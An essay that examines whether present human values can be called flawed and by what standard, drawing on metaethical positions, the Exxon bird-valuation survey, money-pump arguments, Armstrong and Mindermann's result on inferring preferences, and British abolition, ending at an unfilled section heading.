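# Can present human values be called flawed, and by what standard?

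## What it means to call a value flawed

A value is something that a person or group cares about or judges worth having. People judge one another's values as well as their actions. They call the values of slaveholders flawed, or call concern for others parochial if it stops at the national border, and some say that people alive today hold unenlightened values that later generations will regret. Each of these judgments ranks one set of values below another, which raises the question of what standard makes one set better. This question belongs to metaethics, the branch of philosophy that studies what moral claims are about, what could make them true and how anyone could know. According to one argument in the field, the only available standard is itself a set of values grounded in human minds, so anyone who calls human values flawed is judging them by human values.

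### Values, preferences and social approval

Values differ from beliefs. Someone who thinks a rotten bridge will hold has a false belief, and looking underneath would correct it. If he knows the bridge is rotten but does not care who falls, any flaw is in what he cares about, since his belief about the bridge is true.

Philosophers also distinguish instrumental from terminal values. Someone who wants money to buy medicine, and medicine to get well, values both instrumentally, as means. If she wants health for its own sake, then health is one of her terminal values. Facts can show that an instrumental value is misplaced, for example if the medicine doesn't work. They can't show in the same way that a terminal value is misplaced, so it is hard to understand what calling one flawed would mean.

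Choices are an unreliable guide to terminal values. In a discussion of *Valuism*, an essay that proposes an approach to life, one participant gives the example of somebody who would rather eat Cheetos than nachos. Her preference does not show that she values Cheetos for their own sake, or that eating them brings her more of what she does value. It can even be unclear whether a habit of mind expresses a value or a mistake. *Ethics is not geometry*, a LessWrong post, accepts that a mental shortcut which errs in the same direction across many domains is a bias, but warns that searching human behaviour for values would turn up many shortcuts that nobody could confidently classify. For instance, people who become paralysed are extremely depressed only for a time, and lottery winners are very happy only for a time. The post treats this pattern as a way of getting what people prefer, though a critic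 could see it as an error in how emotions respond to gains and losses.

John Wentworth (2025), in *Human Values ≠ Goodness*, draws a different line, between what people yearn for and what those around them tell them to value. To find their yearnings, he says, people should imagine things and notice which ones feel "yummy". His include a working mathematical theory of minds, a great night of dancing and certain restaurant dishes. "Goodness" is what he learned from parents, teachers, religious figures and books, such as not to steal, to share with other children and not to pick his nose. Some of these messages serve everyone, as rules against theft do by building trust. Others, such as respect for one's elders, seem to him suspiciously convenient for the elders. Yearning and Goodness can conflict, as when a gay man grows up in a society that condemns his attraction to men. The condemnation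 mostly doesn't change the attraction, but it adds shame. Wentworth wants people to keep the parts of Goodness that help them get what they yearn for over the long run, and to drop the rest. He does not advise ignoring Goodness altogether, since people who do may end up friendless, broke or in prison.

Social approval and yearning are two standards for calling a value flawed. By the standard of social approval, the gay man's attraction was flawed in many times and places and is sound in others. By the standard of yearning, the society's teaching was at fault. A commenter tested the yearning standard with a sadist who takes great pleasure in torturing animals, though his parents and neighbours all taught him that it is wrong. The commenter asked whether, on Wentworth's account, the sadist should heed that teaching only so far as this lets him torture more animals in the long run. Wentworth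 answered that the sadist would have practical reasons to hold back, such as keeping friends who hate cruelty. He then accepted the wider implication that if nearly all humans enjoyed torturing animals, those humans should, according to their own values, torture lots of them. He thinks people resist this mostly because they want their own values to be the one universal good. His answer is consistent, but it doesn't address the commenter's worry that those values might themselves be bad.

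Another commenter raised a case that yearning alone cannot handle. A heroin addict yearns most strongly for heroin, and his society disapproves. Wentworth's two-part scheme puts him in exactly the same position as the gay man, yet most people see a difference. According to the commenter, the difference is in what each man wants to want. The addict is right that he would prefer not to crave heroin, while the man ashamed of his attraction is wrong to think he wants to be rid of it. What a person wants to want is a standard that comes from inside them, and one of their yearnings can still fail it. Yearning is also too narrow to cover everything people value. One commenter counts helping sick friends among their values, even though buying groceries for a sick friend mostly feels annoying. The definition above therefore includes both what people care about and what they judge worth having, since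 the two do not always coincide.

### The argument for a human standard

The argument that every such standard comes from human minds runs in four steps.

1. To call a value flawed is to rank it below some other value that a person could hold instead.
2. A ranking needs a standard, something that settles which of two values comes out higher.
3. The standard must be one that humans can grasp and care about. Otherwise they could not use it to make the charge, and would have no reason to mind the result.
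4. So the standard is grounded in human cognition.

The reference standard is the standard by which a value is called flawed. A reference value function is that standard written as a function that scores outcomes or sets of values.

It is fairly safe to say that calling a value flawed means ranking it. A cracked cup seems flawed in itself, but the crack counts as a flaw only because an uncracked cup would hold tea better. There is also considerable support for the claim that ranking requires a standard. One reply to Wei Dai's *Six Plausible Meta-Ethical Alternatives*, an essay on what kinds of facts about value might exist, proposes grounding every claim about preference or betterness in values, "since the laws of physics contain no little < or > signs". The philosopher Catherine Wilson has tried to imagine a world without better and worse. When she stipulates that nothing is better than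 anything else, she still finds her knife terrible and her soup delicious. She comes closer by supposing that only particles and physical forces really exist. Her difficulty is good evidence about human habits of mind, but it leaves open whether the rankings people cannot help making reflect anything beyond those habits.

The argument's weak step is its requirement that people be able to grasp the standard and care about it. A surgeon in 1700 who operated with dirty hands had a flawed method, even though he could not have stated the facts about infection that made it flawed. Something can therefore be flawed by a standard that nobody is yet able to grasp. People need to grasp only the standard they themselves use when they call something flawed, which is a smaller claim. They also don't need to care about a standard to apply it correctly. An atheist can correctly work out whether a meal is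 kosher without caring about the answer. Caring would make the answer matter to her, but would not make it more correct.

### Two sets of values that each prefer themselves

An example shows why the argument requires a standard beyond the values being compared. Suppose two sets of values, V and V′, are each used to score two futures, one in which people live by V and one in which they live by V′.

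| | Future in which people live by V | Future in which people live by V′ |
|---|---|---|
| Score according to V | 10 | 7 |
| Score according to V′ | 7 | 10 |

People who hold V prefer the V future by three points, and people who hold V′ prefer the V′ future by the same margin. Each group can truthfully say that, by its own standard, the other's values would lead to a worse world, but this doesn't settle which set of values is better.

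Adding the scores does not break the deadlock. Both futures total 17, but only if a point on the V scale is worth the same as a point on the V′ scale. Multiplying every V′ score by ten leaves the order of preference in V′ unchanged, yet the totals become 80 for the V future and 107 for the V′ future. Choosing how much a point on one scale is worth on the other introduces a new standard that belongs to neither V nor V′.

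Now suppose V's holders also want correction, and so give five extra points to a future in which people live by the values V's holders would reach by learning more and thinking harder. If those values are V′, the V′ future scores 7 + 5 = 12 under the amended V, and the V future still scores 10. V's holders can then say, consistently and without appealing to V′, that their present values are worse than V′. This result depends on how much they care about correction, because with a bonus of c points the V′ future comes out ahead only if c is greater than 3. It also depends on how confident they are that V′ is the corrected version. If they give this probability p, the V′ future has an expected score of 7 + 5p, which exceeds 10 only when p is above 0.6. If V′ had instead come from a drug or a blow to the head, the V′ future would earn no bonus and would still score 7.

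A set of values can therefore be worse than another by its own standard. But that standard still comes from the amended V, and V's holders decide which changes count as learning and which count as damage, such as from a blow to the head. The example also gives no basis for calling values flawed when the people who hold them put no weight on correction.

### The dispute over changing values

Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher, wrote that human value has "evolved and morphed over time" and would continue to do so. Robin Hanson, an economist, agreed that it was acceptable, if not ideal, for our descendants' values to differ from ours, as ours differ from our ancestors'. In *Value Deathism*, Vladimir Nesov compared this attitude to that of people who persuade themselves that death is desirable because they believe they cannot escape it. He argued that if future agents hold different values, the future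 will not be optimised according to our values and will be nowhere near as good as it could have been. On his view, gradual change leads to the same loss as sudden change, and the loss is no less bad if nobody can prevent it.

In the comments, a defender of the post argued that values drift, so the future is not optimised, so it is worse than an optimised one, and drift is therefore bad "pretty much by definition". A critic replied that the future is not optimised for the original values but fits the new values better, so it is bad from the original viewpoint and better from the new one. Saying "optimised" without naming the values that define the optimum, the critic said, mistakes a feature of one's own viewpoint for a feature of the world. This objection seems right. Nesov names a value system when he says that the future will not be optimised according to our values, but not when he goes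 on to say that it will be less good. His conclusion follows from the top row of the table above, since 7 is less than 10, but that row gives holders of V′ no reason to agree.

Other commenters suggested details for the amended version of V. One conceded that drift is bad in the literal sense but said that his current values include a wish to have them updated. He wants people who have seen what the future is like to make the decisions about it, whether or not he lives to be one of them. Another claimed that his values were better than his ancestors', and not merely because they were his. His ancestors disapproved of lending money at interest, and he believes they would have changed their minds had they seen how well loans work in a modern economy. If he is right, they were mistaken about means, and their terminal values may have been the same as his. One commenter also pointed out that evolution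 had already replaced each adult's values once, at puberty, and asked whether adults would give up valuing sex to undo the change. Most would refuse, but an adult answers from the bottom row of the table, so the refusal does not show that the change was an improvement by any standard the child had.

"Our values" is also ambiguous. One commenter distinguished the values of modern, educated Westerners from a core common to all civilisations, such as the belief that it is wrong to stab someone who has just saved your life. People who say calmly that values have always changed seem to mean the Western values, while those who fear the loss of human values seem to mean the common core. If so, the two camps may hardly disagree. Another commenter suspected that anyone content with a world optimised for other values is not really thinking of terminal values, but imagines that humanity will come to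 understand better what it wanted all along.

Distinguishing the kinds of change resolves much of the disagreement. Learning that loans work does not change terminal values. A correction that counts as an improvement by V's own standard scores 12, not 7. Nesov's lament applies to the remaining kind of change, in which new terminal values replace old ones and the people who held the old ones would not endorse the new ones however long they reflected. In that case, it correctly describes what those people stand to lose.

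### Three readings of "grounded in human cognition"

The conclusion of the four-step argument can mean at least three things, and they are far from equally strong.

On the *application reading*, humans must be able to apply the standard. They need the concepts to formulate it and the mental ability to use it to compare cases.

On the *content reading*, human attitudes determine what the standard requires. If people had cared about different things, a different ranking would have been correct.

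On the *authority reading*, people have reason to follow the standard only because of their attitudes. Someone who did not care about it, or about anything connected with it, would have no reason to comply.

Ordinary examples show that a standard can satisfy one of these readings and fail another. Arithmetic satisfies the application reading because people do it with human brains, but it fails the content reading because 7 + 5 would still be 12 if everybody wished otherwise. What counts as dangerous blood pressure depends on human arteries and not on anyone's opinion, yet a patient arguably has reason to lower his blood pressure only if he cares about staying alive or about something that requires it. The standard's authority would then depend on attitudes, though its content does not. Traffic rules are the reverse case. The correct side of the road depends only on convention, but a driver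 who cares nothing for convention or for other people still seems to have reason to keep to that side.

The four steps establish the application reading and little more. Anyone who calls a value flawed uses a standard, and humans can only use standards they can understand. That doesn't make the standard about human minds, just as judging a table's length by eye doesn't make the length a fact about eyesight.

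The argument needs a further premise to reach the content reading, namely that nothing apart from attitudes could make one ranking correct and another incorrect. The remark about physics suggests this premise but does not supply it. The laws of physics also do not state that a valid proof is better than an invalid one, yet few people conclude that validity depends on what they want. Someone who believes in independent moral truths can accept that physics does not contain them and ask why anyone would expect it to.

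The authority reading depends on a separate premise, internalism about reasons, which philosophers dispute. It holds that a consideration gives a person a reason only if it connects with something the person already cares about, or would come to care about through sound deliberation. The requirement that humans be able to care about the standard is similar but weaker, because caring might result from recognising a truth. Dai's first possibility is an example. In it, there are facts about what preferences one should have, species that build large civilisations tend to discover them, and most intelligent beings therefore end up with similar preferences. Humans could then care about the standard because they grasped it, but their caring would not be part of what made it correct.

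People who say that human values cannot be flawed "because every standard is human" usually need the content reading of that claim. They have shown only the application reading, under which human values could still be badly wrong.

### What justifies the standard

Suppose someone shows that present values rank below some alternative by a reference standard, R. A defender of present values can ask why R should be the judge. If the answer is that R is better than rival standards, then by the argument's second step "better" also needs a standard, R₂, and the same question arises for R₂. This is the regress of justification, and changing the vocabulary does not stop it. Finlay (2024), in *Beyond Normativity*, describes metaethics as a futile circle in which philosophers repeat the same moves for "ought", then for "value", then for "justification" and "authority". He blames a four-way ambiguity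 in all normative language.

The regress is less of a threat than it may seem. It can be plainly true that a value is flawed by standard R even while people dispute whether R is the right standard, just as a ruler can measure a plank without proof that centimetres are the right unit. The regress does threaten the claim that a value is flawed without qualification, and not merely by one standard among many. Defending that claim requires stopping the regress somewhere, and philosophers have proposed three ways to do so.

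One is mutual support, in which judgements about cases, general principles and background theories each make the others somewhat more credible, and people adjust all of them until they fit together. Philosophers call the result reflective equilibrium. No single element has to support all the others. But more than one arrangement may fit. If V and V′ are both fully coherent, each set supports itself, and the same table can be drawn with two equilibria in place of two sets of values.

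The chain could also end in a fact independent of us. If some things are better than others whatever anyone thinks or wants, R is the right standard because it matches that fact. This would support the unqualified charge that human values are flawed. But anyone who holds this view must explain how humans come to know such facts and why they should care about them.

The last is a choice, or a commitment that works like one. At some point people simply stand by a standard. Wentworth comes close to this when he says that one does not argue against a utility function, the scoring of outcomes that expresses what an agent wants. He holds that a person must at some point decide what counts as evidence about value, and he is unwilling to count social messages. One commenter observed that the post gives no reason for counting yearning either. A person who simply stands by R can oppose those who stand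 by something else, and can try to persuade or restrain them, but has no ground for saying that they made an error in choosing.

### The main metaethical positions

The standard positions in metaethics differ over what could make the charge of being flawed true.

*Moral realism* holds that some things are right or valuable whatever anyone thinks, wants or would want. For a realist, a value is flawed if it gets those things wrong, even if every human shares it.

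*Idealising subjectivism* holds that something is valuable for a person because an improved version of that person, better informed or more consistent, would value it. On this view, a person's present values are flawed where the improved version would give them up.

According to *constructivism*, truths about value depend on what follows from the standpoint of an agent who values things. On this view, a person's value is flawed if thinking through their own standpoint would rule it out. Some constructivists think every agent's standpoint leads to the same conclusions, while others think the conclusions vary with what the agent valued at the start.

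*Relativism* holds that a moral claim is true or false only relative to the standards of some person or society. On this view, calling a value "flawed" is meaningful once someone specifies the standard, just as "to the left" is meaningful once someone says where they are standing.

*Error theory* is the view that people who make ordinary moral claims are trying to describe objective moral facts, and that no such facts exist, so the claims are false. An error theorist can still point out that a person's values conflict with one another or defeat the person's own aims, but denies that anyone's values are morally flawed in the sense most speakers intend.

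The list is incomplete, so refuting four of these positions would not prove the fifth. *Some Unattractive Meta-Ethical Positions, Free to a Good Home* (2018), a page from an online notebook, accuses the field of "a severe lack of logical imagination" and lists further positions that its writer considers free of obvious contradiction and missing from the literature. Writers also use the labels differently. Dai uses "relativist" for the possibility that there are no facts about what everyone should value, but there are facts about the right way to turn emotions, drives and circular preferences into consistent preferences. On that view, a person could reflect carefully and still arrive at their values in the wrong way.

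Dai's fourth and fifth possibilities don't rely on those facts either. They differ on whether a person's reflection converges. In the fourth it does, so the values that survive reflection can reasonably count as that person's real values and can be used to judge the ones they hold now. In the fifth, reflection is so sensitive to its starting point that the result depends on the order in which someone meets the arguments, or on whether they drank a cup of coffee first. A person's present values might then be flawed by the standard they would reach with the coffee and sound by the standard they would reach without it.

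## Inconsistent values: paying the same to save 2,000 birds as 200,000

The least demanding standard for calling a value flawed is consistency with the person's other values. A critic who uses this standard only has to show that the person's values conflict, without assuming any moral facts or giving an account of how people ought to reflect. A survey about birds and waste oil seems to show such a conflict in ordinary people.

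### The pond survey

In March 1989 the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska and spilled about 11 million gallons of crude oil. Government claims against Exxon were likely to include harm to wildlife that most Americans would never see. The method for valuing such harm was contingent valuation, in which researchers ask people how much they would pay for something no market sells. Exxon hired economists at Research Triangle Institute, a non-profit, to test the method.

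For *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation* (1992), Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues recruited shoppers at two malls in suburban Atlanta. The shoppers read about migratory waterfowl that die after landing in ponds of waste oil along the Central Flyway, a migration route through the middle of the United States. A proposed regulation would make the owners cover the ponds with wire netting, and oil companies would pass on the cost. Each shopper wrote the most their household would agree to pay each year in higher prices. The researchers randomly assigned each person one of three versions of the questionnaire, which differed only in how many birds the nets would save and what share of the flyway's 8.5 million waterfowl this was.

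| Birds saved each year | Share of the flyway's birds, as described to respondents | Mean offer | Median offer | Mean offer per bird |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | much less than 1% | $80 | $25 | 4 cents |
| 20,000 | less than 1% | $78 | $25 | 0.4 cents |
| 200,000 | about 2% | $88 | $25 | 0.04 cents |

These figures cover the 855 answers that remained after screening, out of 1,205 completed questionnaires. No difference between any two groups was statistically significant. Offers varied widely within each group, so a modest effect is still possible. A rough calculation from the published figures suggests that people offered between $21 less and $37 more, on average, for 200,000 birds than for 2,000. Even at the top of that range, saving a hundred times as many birds would have raised the average offer by less than half. Psychologists call this pattern scope neglect.

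People who had hunted waterfowl tended to offer more in all three groups, as did people who agreed that any waterfowl death is a serious problem. So the answers were not just noise, even though the number of birds hardly affected them.

### The dispute over such surveys

Exxon paid for the study while facing claims for this kind of damage, which is a reason for caution. Desvousges recalled in 2010 that he had expected the survey to pass the test and that the result surprised him. The same team asked other shoppers about two programmes to limit the damage from oil spills, one covering only small spills and the other covering large ones as well. Respondents offered no more for the larger programme. But the answers depended heavily on the form of the question. When the researchers asked for a yes or no to a payment of $1,000 a year, 34% said yes, but only 3% of those who named their own figure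 wrote $1,000 or more.

The bird study influenced a panel of experts convened by the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration. According to Desvousges, Arrow, Solow and colleagues (1993), in *Report of the NOAA Panel on Contingent Valuation*, mentioned the study and called for a scope test, in which separate samples value different amounts of the same good. Supporters of contingent valuation thought careful surveys could produce reliable figures. Carson, Mitchell and colleagues (2003), in *Contingent Valuation and Lost Passive Use*, reported asking a national sample of US households what they would pay to prevent another spill like that of the *Exxon Valdez*.

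Later research left the matter unsettled. Kevin Boyle, who worked on the bird study, wrote in a foreword to Desvousges and colleagues' second edition that detecting a response to quantity remained difficult. He thought the original design was partly to blame, because each respondent saw only one number of birds, whereas shoppers can normally compare alternatives side by side. He cited a study by Foster and Mourato in which people responded more to quantity when they chose among several options than when they valued one. But he added that surveys offering several options may exaggerate what people would really pay even more.

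The design also limits what the study shows about anyone's values. Each respondent saw only one version, so nobody gave two conflicting answers. Because the researchers assigned the versions at random, we can reasonably infer that a typical respondent would have offered about as much whichever version they received. But respondents might have answered differently if they had seen all three numbers.

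Suppose, though, that one household really would pay $80 to save any batch of 2,000 birds and $88 to save 200,000 at once. A fundraiser who asked for two batches separately could collect $160 for 4,000 birds, nearly twice what the household would pay to save all 200,000 together. A consistent household could offer less for the second batch because it had already saved the first. But if it judges each batch alone, its spending depends on how the fundraiser groups the birds, and few people would defend that as something they value.

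### A money pump

Circular preferences show the cost of inconsistency more clearly. Suppose a traveller prefers a week in the mountains to a week at the seaside, a week in a city to the mountains, and the seaside to the city. In each case she would pay up to $50 to switch to the holiday she prefers. She holds a ticket for the seaside, and an agent charges $20 for each exchange.

1. She pays $20 to exchange the seaside for the mountains.
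2. She pays $20 to exchange the mountains for the city.
3. She pays $20 to exchange the city for the seaside.

She now has the ticket she started with and $60 less. If nothing changes her mind, ten rounds cost her $600. Philosophers call this a money pump. No scores could represent her preferences. The mountains would have to score higher than the seaside, the city higher than the mountains, and the seaside higher than the city, so the seaside would have to score higher than itself.

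The traveller would rather have the seaside ticket and her $60 than the ticket alone. Her preferences have led her to a worse result by her own standard, so we can call them flawed without appealing to an outside one.

She can repair the circle by reversing any one of the three preferences.

| Preference she reverses | Resulting order, best first |
|---|---|
| Seaside over city | City, mountains, seaside |
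| City over mountains | Mountains, seaside, city |
| Mountains over seaside | Seaside, city, mountains |

Each repair stops the money pump but puts a different holiday first, and consistency gives her no reason to choose one over another. She might keep the preferences she feels most sure of, or look for a principle that explains two of them, but either way she would be relying on a standard besides consistency.

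The same holds for the birds. A household that counts every bird equally and keeps its $80 offer for 2,000 birds should offer $8,000 a year for 200,000. If it instead keeps its $88 offer for 200,000, it should offer 88 cents for 2,000. Either change would make the household consistent, but the first values each bird about ninety times as much as the second. Inconsistency can therefore show that some of a person's values need to change, but it cannot support the claim that people care too little about birds.

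### One agent, three sets of values

The argument so far assumes that the critic knows what the person values. In practice, critics infer this largely from what people say and do, and the same behaviour can come from unusual values or from bad reasoning about ordinary ones.

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, gives a simple example in *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever*. An agent called H does nothing except press one of two buttons, B0 or B1, each turn. It starts with B0 and switches to the other button whenever, and only when, an onlooker presses a third button, X.

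Suppose H runs for ten turns and the onlooker presses X once, after the fourth turn. H presses B0 four times and B1 six times. Armstrong describes three things H might value, and the explanation of what X does is different for each.

| What H values | What X does on this account | H's score out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Pressing B0 | Overrides H's wishes, like forced brain surgery | 4 |
| Pressing B1 | Frees H from a constraint, like a tiresome social duty | 6 |
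| Pressing B0 before X and B1 after it | Changes which button H enjoys | 10 |

H's behaviour is fully known, yet all three accounts fit it. H has suffered a serious injury according to one account and has done perfectly according to another.

One commenter objected that H has no values, just as a retractable pen has none even though it too behaves differently when someone presses a button. The commenter thought an agent could be said to have a reward only if it predicts the results of its actions and chooses the action that scores best. Armstrong replied that many of people's unexamined values behave like H, since passing influences sway them and it is unclear whether those influences are relevant to the value. The objection is fair when applied to H, which is too simple to settle anything about people. But Armstrong offered H only as an illustration, and he also gave a general argument that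 applies to agents of any complexity.

### Splitting behaviour into values and reasoning

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, set the argument out formally. It has three elements:

- A *policy*, π, specifies what a person does in every possible situation.
- A *reward function*, R, gives each action in each situation a score from −1 to 1. It represents what the person values.
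- A *planner*, p, turns a reward function into a policy. It represents how the person reasons, including every bias.

A planner p and a reward function R together explain the person's behaviour π if p(R) = π. An observer who knows π completely can predict everything the person will do, so watching for longer adds no information. The task is to infer p and R from π.

Many pairs satisfy the equation. For any reward function whatever, there is a planner that ignores it and returns π. Take a respondent who would offer $80 however many birds the nets would save. All of these pairs predict her answers perfectly:

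| Her reasoning (p) | Her values (R) |
|---|---|
| Neglects numbers when turning values into offers | Every bird saved counts |
| Always picks the highest-scoring action | 1 for whatever she in fact does, 0 for anything else |
| Always picks the lowest-scoring action | −1 for whatever she in fact does, 0 for anything else |
| Produces the same behaviour whatever she values | 0 for everything |

Most people would choose the explanation in the top row. Her behavior also fits an opposite explanation, in which she wants the birds dead and her reasoning reverses her aims as well as neglecting numbers. In symbols, −p is the planner that treats any reward function as its negative, so −p(−R) = p(R) = π.

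When several theories fit the evidence, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given object. Suppose the shortest program for the explanation in the top row is 10,000 bits long. A short addition to it can apply the planner to the reward function to get π. Another can turn π into a planner that ignores its input and pair it with a reward of zero. If the additions together take 100 bits, the explanation on which she values nothing needs at most 10,100 bits. It may need far fewer, because it doesn't have to separate her values from her biases. Reversing both signs also takes only a few bits, so simplicity is little help in determining whether she cares about birds or wants them dead.

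The proof assumes a reasonable programming language, since someone could design one that abbreviates the favoured explanation to a single symbol. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the explanations people find sensible are considerably more complex than the empty ones. Their main evidence is how much detail a full account of human bias would need, such as why irrelevant numbers seem to affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. If the conjecture is true, simplicity favours the empty explanations. Otherwise the two kinds are about equally simple, so simplicity still gives no reason to prefer the sensible one.

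### Assumptions that would settle it

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs normative assumptions about which values are likely or what counts as reasoning well, and that observation alone cannot supply these. They compare this to David Hume's claim that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is without adding a premise. People often agree when they judge one another's values and mistakes, so they must already share some assumptions of this kind.

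One possible assumption is that people are roughly rational and make only random errors. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes the version most common in machine learning, in which the probability that someone chooses an option is proportional to exp(βU), where U is the option's expected utility to them and β measures how reliably they choose well. If β is 1, an option worth two points more than another is about seven times as likely to be chosen. This assumption usually gives a definite answer, but it treats every systematic error as a value. It would imply that the people surveyed really do value saving 2,000 birds about as much as saving 200,000.

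An observer could instead start from a list of known biases, but would have to decide whether scope neglect belongs on it, which is the point in dispute. If it does, the respondent values each bird and her offer is a mistake.

A commenter on Armstrong's post suggested assuming that people learn. A small child with a cupcake and a cricket in front of him puts the cricket in his mouth and cries. By the fiftieth time he reliably takes the cupcake and smiles, which is good evidence that he prefers it. The assumption works well where choices recur and their results are obvious. It helps less with the birds, because someone who pays more for petrol never sees how many birds the nets have saved.

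Looking at how a person reaches a decision might also help to identify their values. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. Only a pair of tens in Bob's hand could beat hers, but he has been betting with great confidence. She calls. Perhaps she wants his money and has worked out that he is unlikely to hold the tens. Or perhaps she wants to charm him by letting him win, and his confidence has convinced her that he holds them. She makes the same decision either way, but by a different procedure. Inferring her values from that procedure still requires an assumption about what its parts mean, for instance that a quantity labelled as her chance of winning really is her estimate of that chance.

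The result therefore shows that behaviour alone cannot prove anyone inconsistent. The critic also needs some view of what good reasoning is or what people are likely to want. The result does not show that people have no values, or that every account of those values is equally good.

### Bias or preference: the birds again

Phil Goetz goes further in the LessWrong post *Only humans can have human values*, arguing that there may be no fact about where a bias ends and a preference begins. He imagines interviewing a man named Fred, writing down a utility function based on his answers, and then finding that Fred's behaviour departs from it in the same direction every time. Fred may be biased, or his beliefs and habits of thought may together implement a preference he never mentioned.

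Goetz supports this with a story he heard in a recorded lecture and calls allegedly true. A psychology professor used to pace while he taught. His students looked interested whenever he moved to the left and bored whenever he moved to the right, and by the end of term he was giving the whole lecture from the front left corner without noticing. Goetz asks whether the professor had a bias towards the left or a preference for attentive students, and says there is no right answer.

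The birds fit Goetz's pattern quite well. Suppose Fred says that every bird matters, then offers $80 to save any number of them. His offer could reflect a value he didn't mention. He may want to do his part in a good cause, and his part may be $80 however large the cause is. He may think oil companies should clean up their ponds and be willing to pay for a rule that makes them do it. Or he may care about the survival of the flock rather than individual birds, in which case even 200,000 deaths, about 2% of the flyway's waterfowl, might seem minor to him. None of these values is foolish, and none requires his offer to rise in proportion to the number of birds.

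Two pieces of evidence count against reading the offers simply as preferences. The gap between 34% and 3% in the oil-spill survey suggests that the sums people state depend heavily on how the question is asked, and a settled value should not change with the wording. And if people respond more to quantity when they compare options, as Foster and Mourato found, many may want the number to count once they notice it. Neither point is decisive, because a side-by-side comparison might create a concern with numbers rather than reveal one.

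Goetz would probably accept the last point, since he holds that a value consists of a person's knowledge, ways of thinking and environment. On this view, giving Fred a comparison sheet gives him a different value. But that makes it almost impossible for Fred to discover that he had been wrong about what he wanted, and people seem to make such discoveries often. Goetz sees a similar problem in the rule that whatever an organism is drawn to is its true preference. He says that this rule, applied consistently, defines our present selves as optimal.

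Matt Simpson, in a reply to Goetz's post, regards himself as only some of the programs running in his brain. The program that pulls his hand from a hot stove happens to serve his values, while the one that makes him want to attack other men works against them. On this view, Fred could resolve his inconsistency by disowning whatever process leads him to ignore numbers. Simpson admits that deciding which programs are him is hard. Fred would need a standard for deciding this too, and consistency can't provide one, because he could also become consistent by disowning his belief that every bird matters.

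### Whether values have to be consistent

People often use the money pump to support expected utility theory, which requires much more than avoiding circular preferences. The theory holds that a rational agent acts as if maximising the average value of a single score, weighted by probability. Among other things, the agent must have complete preferences, meaning that for any two options it prefers one or is indifferent between them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that rational agents need not meet this standard, and that meeting it would not be enough to make an agent rational. The theory does not determine which preferences are acceptable, so someone could satisfy it perfectly while wanting terrible things.

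Someone might reasonably have incomplete preferences, which no single score can represent. Suppose a student cannot rank a career as a doctor against one as a cellist, and an extra $1,000 for the medical career doesn't settle the matter. She isn't indifferent between the two, because if she were, the extra money would have decided it. Yet it is hard to see what mistake she has made.

A defender of the theory can point out that someone with incomplete preferences could also lose money. She might exchange the medical career with the extra $1,000 for the cello, since neither seems better to her, and then exchange the cello for the medical career without the $1,000, which she ranks below what she had at first. But she can avoid this by refusing any option that is worse than one she has already given up. This rule lets her keep her incomplete preferences without losing the $1,000 in this way.

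The traveller with circular preferences could also protect herself by refusing the last exchange, but she would then be turning down a holiday she says she prefers at a price she says she would pay. Her rule overrides one of her preferences, whereas the student's rule guides the student only where she has no preference. The money pump is therefore a good objection to circular preferences and a much weaker one to incomplete ones.

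Incompleteness also offers another reading of the bird survey. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) points out that a fully rational person can look less than fully rational when forced to choose between options she cannot compare. The questionnaire asked for a sum of money, and many respondents may never have had a view on how much saving a bird is worth in dollars. A respondent without one would have to come up with a figure on the spot, and $25 may feel like a decent amount to give to a good cause. She could be fully committed to saving more birds rather than fewer at the same cost, and still have no answer to how much more she should pay. In that case, her answer would reveal neither a bias in pursuing her values nor a settled preference for ignoring numbers.

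## The abolition of slavery: judging past values by later ones

People who condemn slavery usually mean that its defenders' values were wrong and that ours, on this point, are better, not only that the defenders were inconsistent. Philosophers call such an improvement in values or practices moral progress, and abolition is their favourite example. *Moral progress in beliefs and practices*, a post on the philosophy blog Justice Everywhere, says that people dispute whether there is any moral progress, but hardly anyone disputes that if there is, abolition is a case of it.

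### How Britain abolished slavery

Between the fifteenth and nineteenth centuries, European traders shipped about twelve million Africans across the Atlantic, according to Gresham College's *How we Learned that Slavery is Wrong*. Between 10% and 15% died on the voyage, and at least as many died within a year of landing. The survivors and their children faced slavery for life. A history by the Sentience Institute, a research group that studies social movements, traces the British campaign through court cases, committees and acts of Parliament.

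| Year | Event |
|---|---|
| 1772 | In *Somerset v. Stewart*, Lord Mansfield rules that a master cannot forcibly take an enslaved man out of England to sell him abroad |
| 1787 | Campaigners in London form a committee to abolish the slave trade |
| 1792 | The House of Commons votes to end the trade gradually, but the House of Lords does not agree |
| 1807 | Parliament bans the British slave trade |
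| 1833 | Parliament votes to abolish slavery in most of the empire |

The campaign spread fast after 1787. HistPhil's *New Works in the Field* (2023) describes many pamphlets, sermons and petitions, and a boycott of slave-grown sugar that crossed religious and social divides. A conservative reaction to the French Revolution then stalled the movement, until activists in Britain and resistance by enslaved people revived it. In December 1831 tens of thousands of enslaved people in Jamaica rebelled, and Parliament passed the abolition act less than two years later. The act paid slaveholders £20 million in compensation but paid nothing to the people they had enslaved, most of whom had to keep working for their former owners as "apprentices" until 1838.

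### What each side said

Few defenders claimed that slavery was good in itself. The Acton Institute notes that European and American elites mostly ignored the ethics of the trade, called it a regrettable necessity, or accepted it as a fact of life. Merchants warned Parliament that abolition would ruin British ports and hand the business to France. Others pointed out that the Bible regulates slavery without forbidding it. Many also said that enslaved people were content, and better off than they would have been in Africa or as poor labourers in England.

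People who had been enslaved answered these claims in print. Ottobah Cugoano, kidnapped into slavery as a boy in what is now Ghana, argued in 1787 that anyone who makes another person work without agreement robs that person every day, so the victim has a duty to escape. In his 1789 autobiography, Olaudah Equiano asked Christian slave traders whether they had learned such conduct from a God who told them to treat others as they wished to be treated. Mary Prince, born into slavery in Bermuda, said in her 1831 history that a man who says slaves are happy and do not want to be free is either ignorant or lying, and that she had never heard a slave say so.

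### What the defenders got wrong

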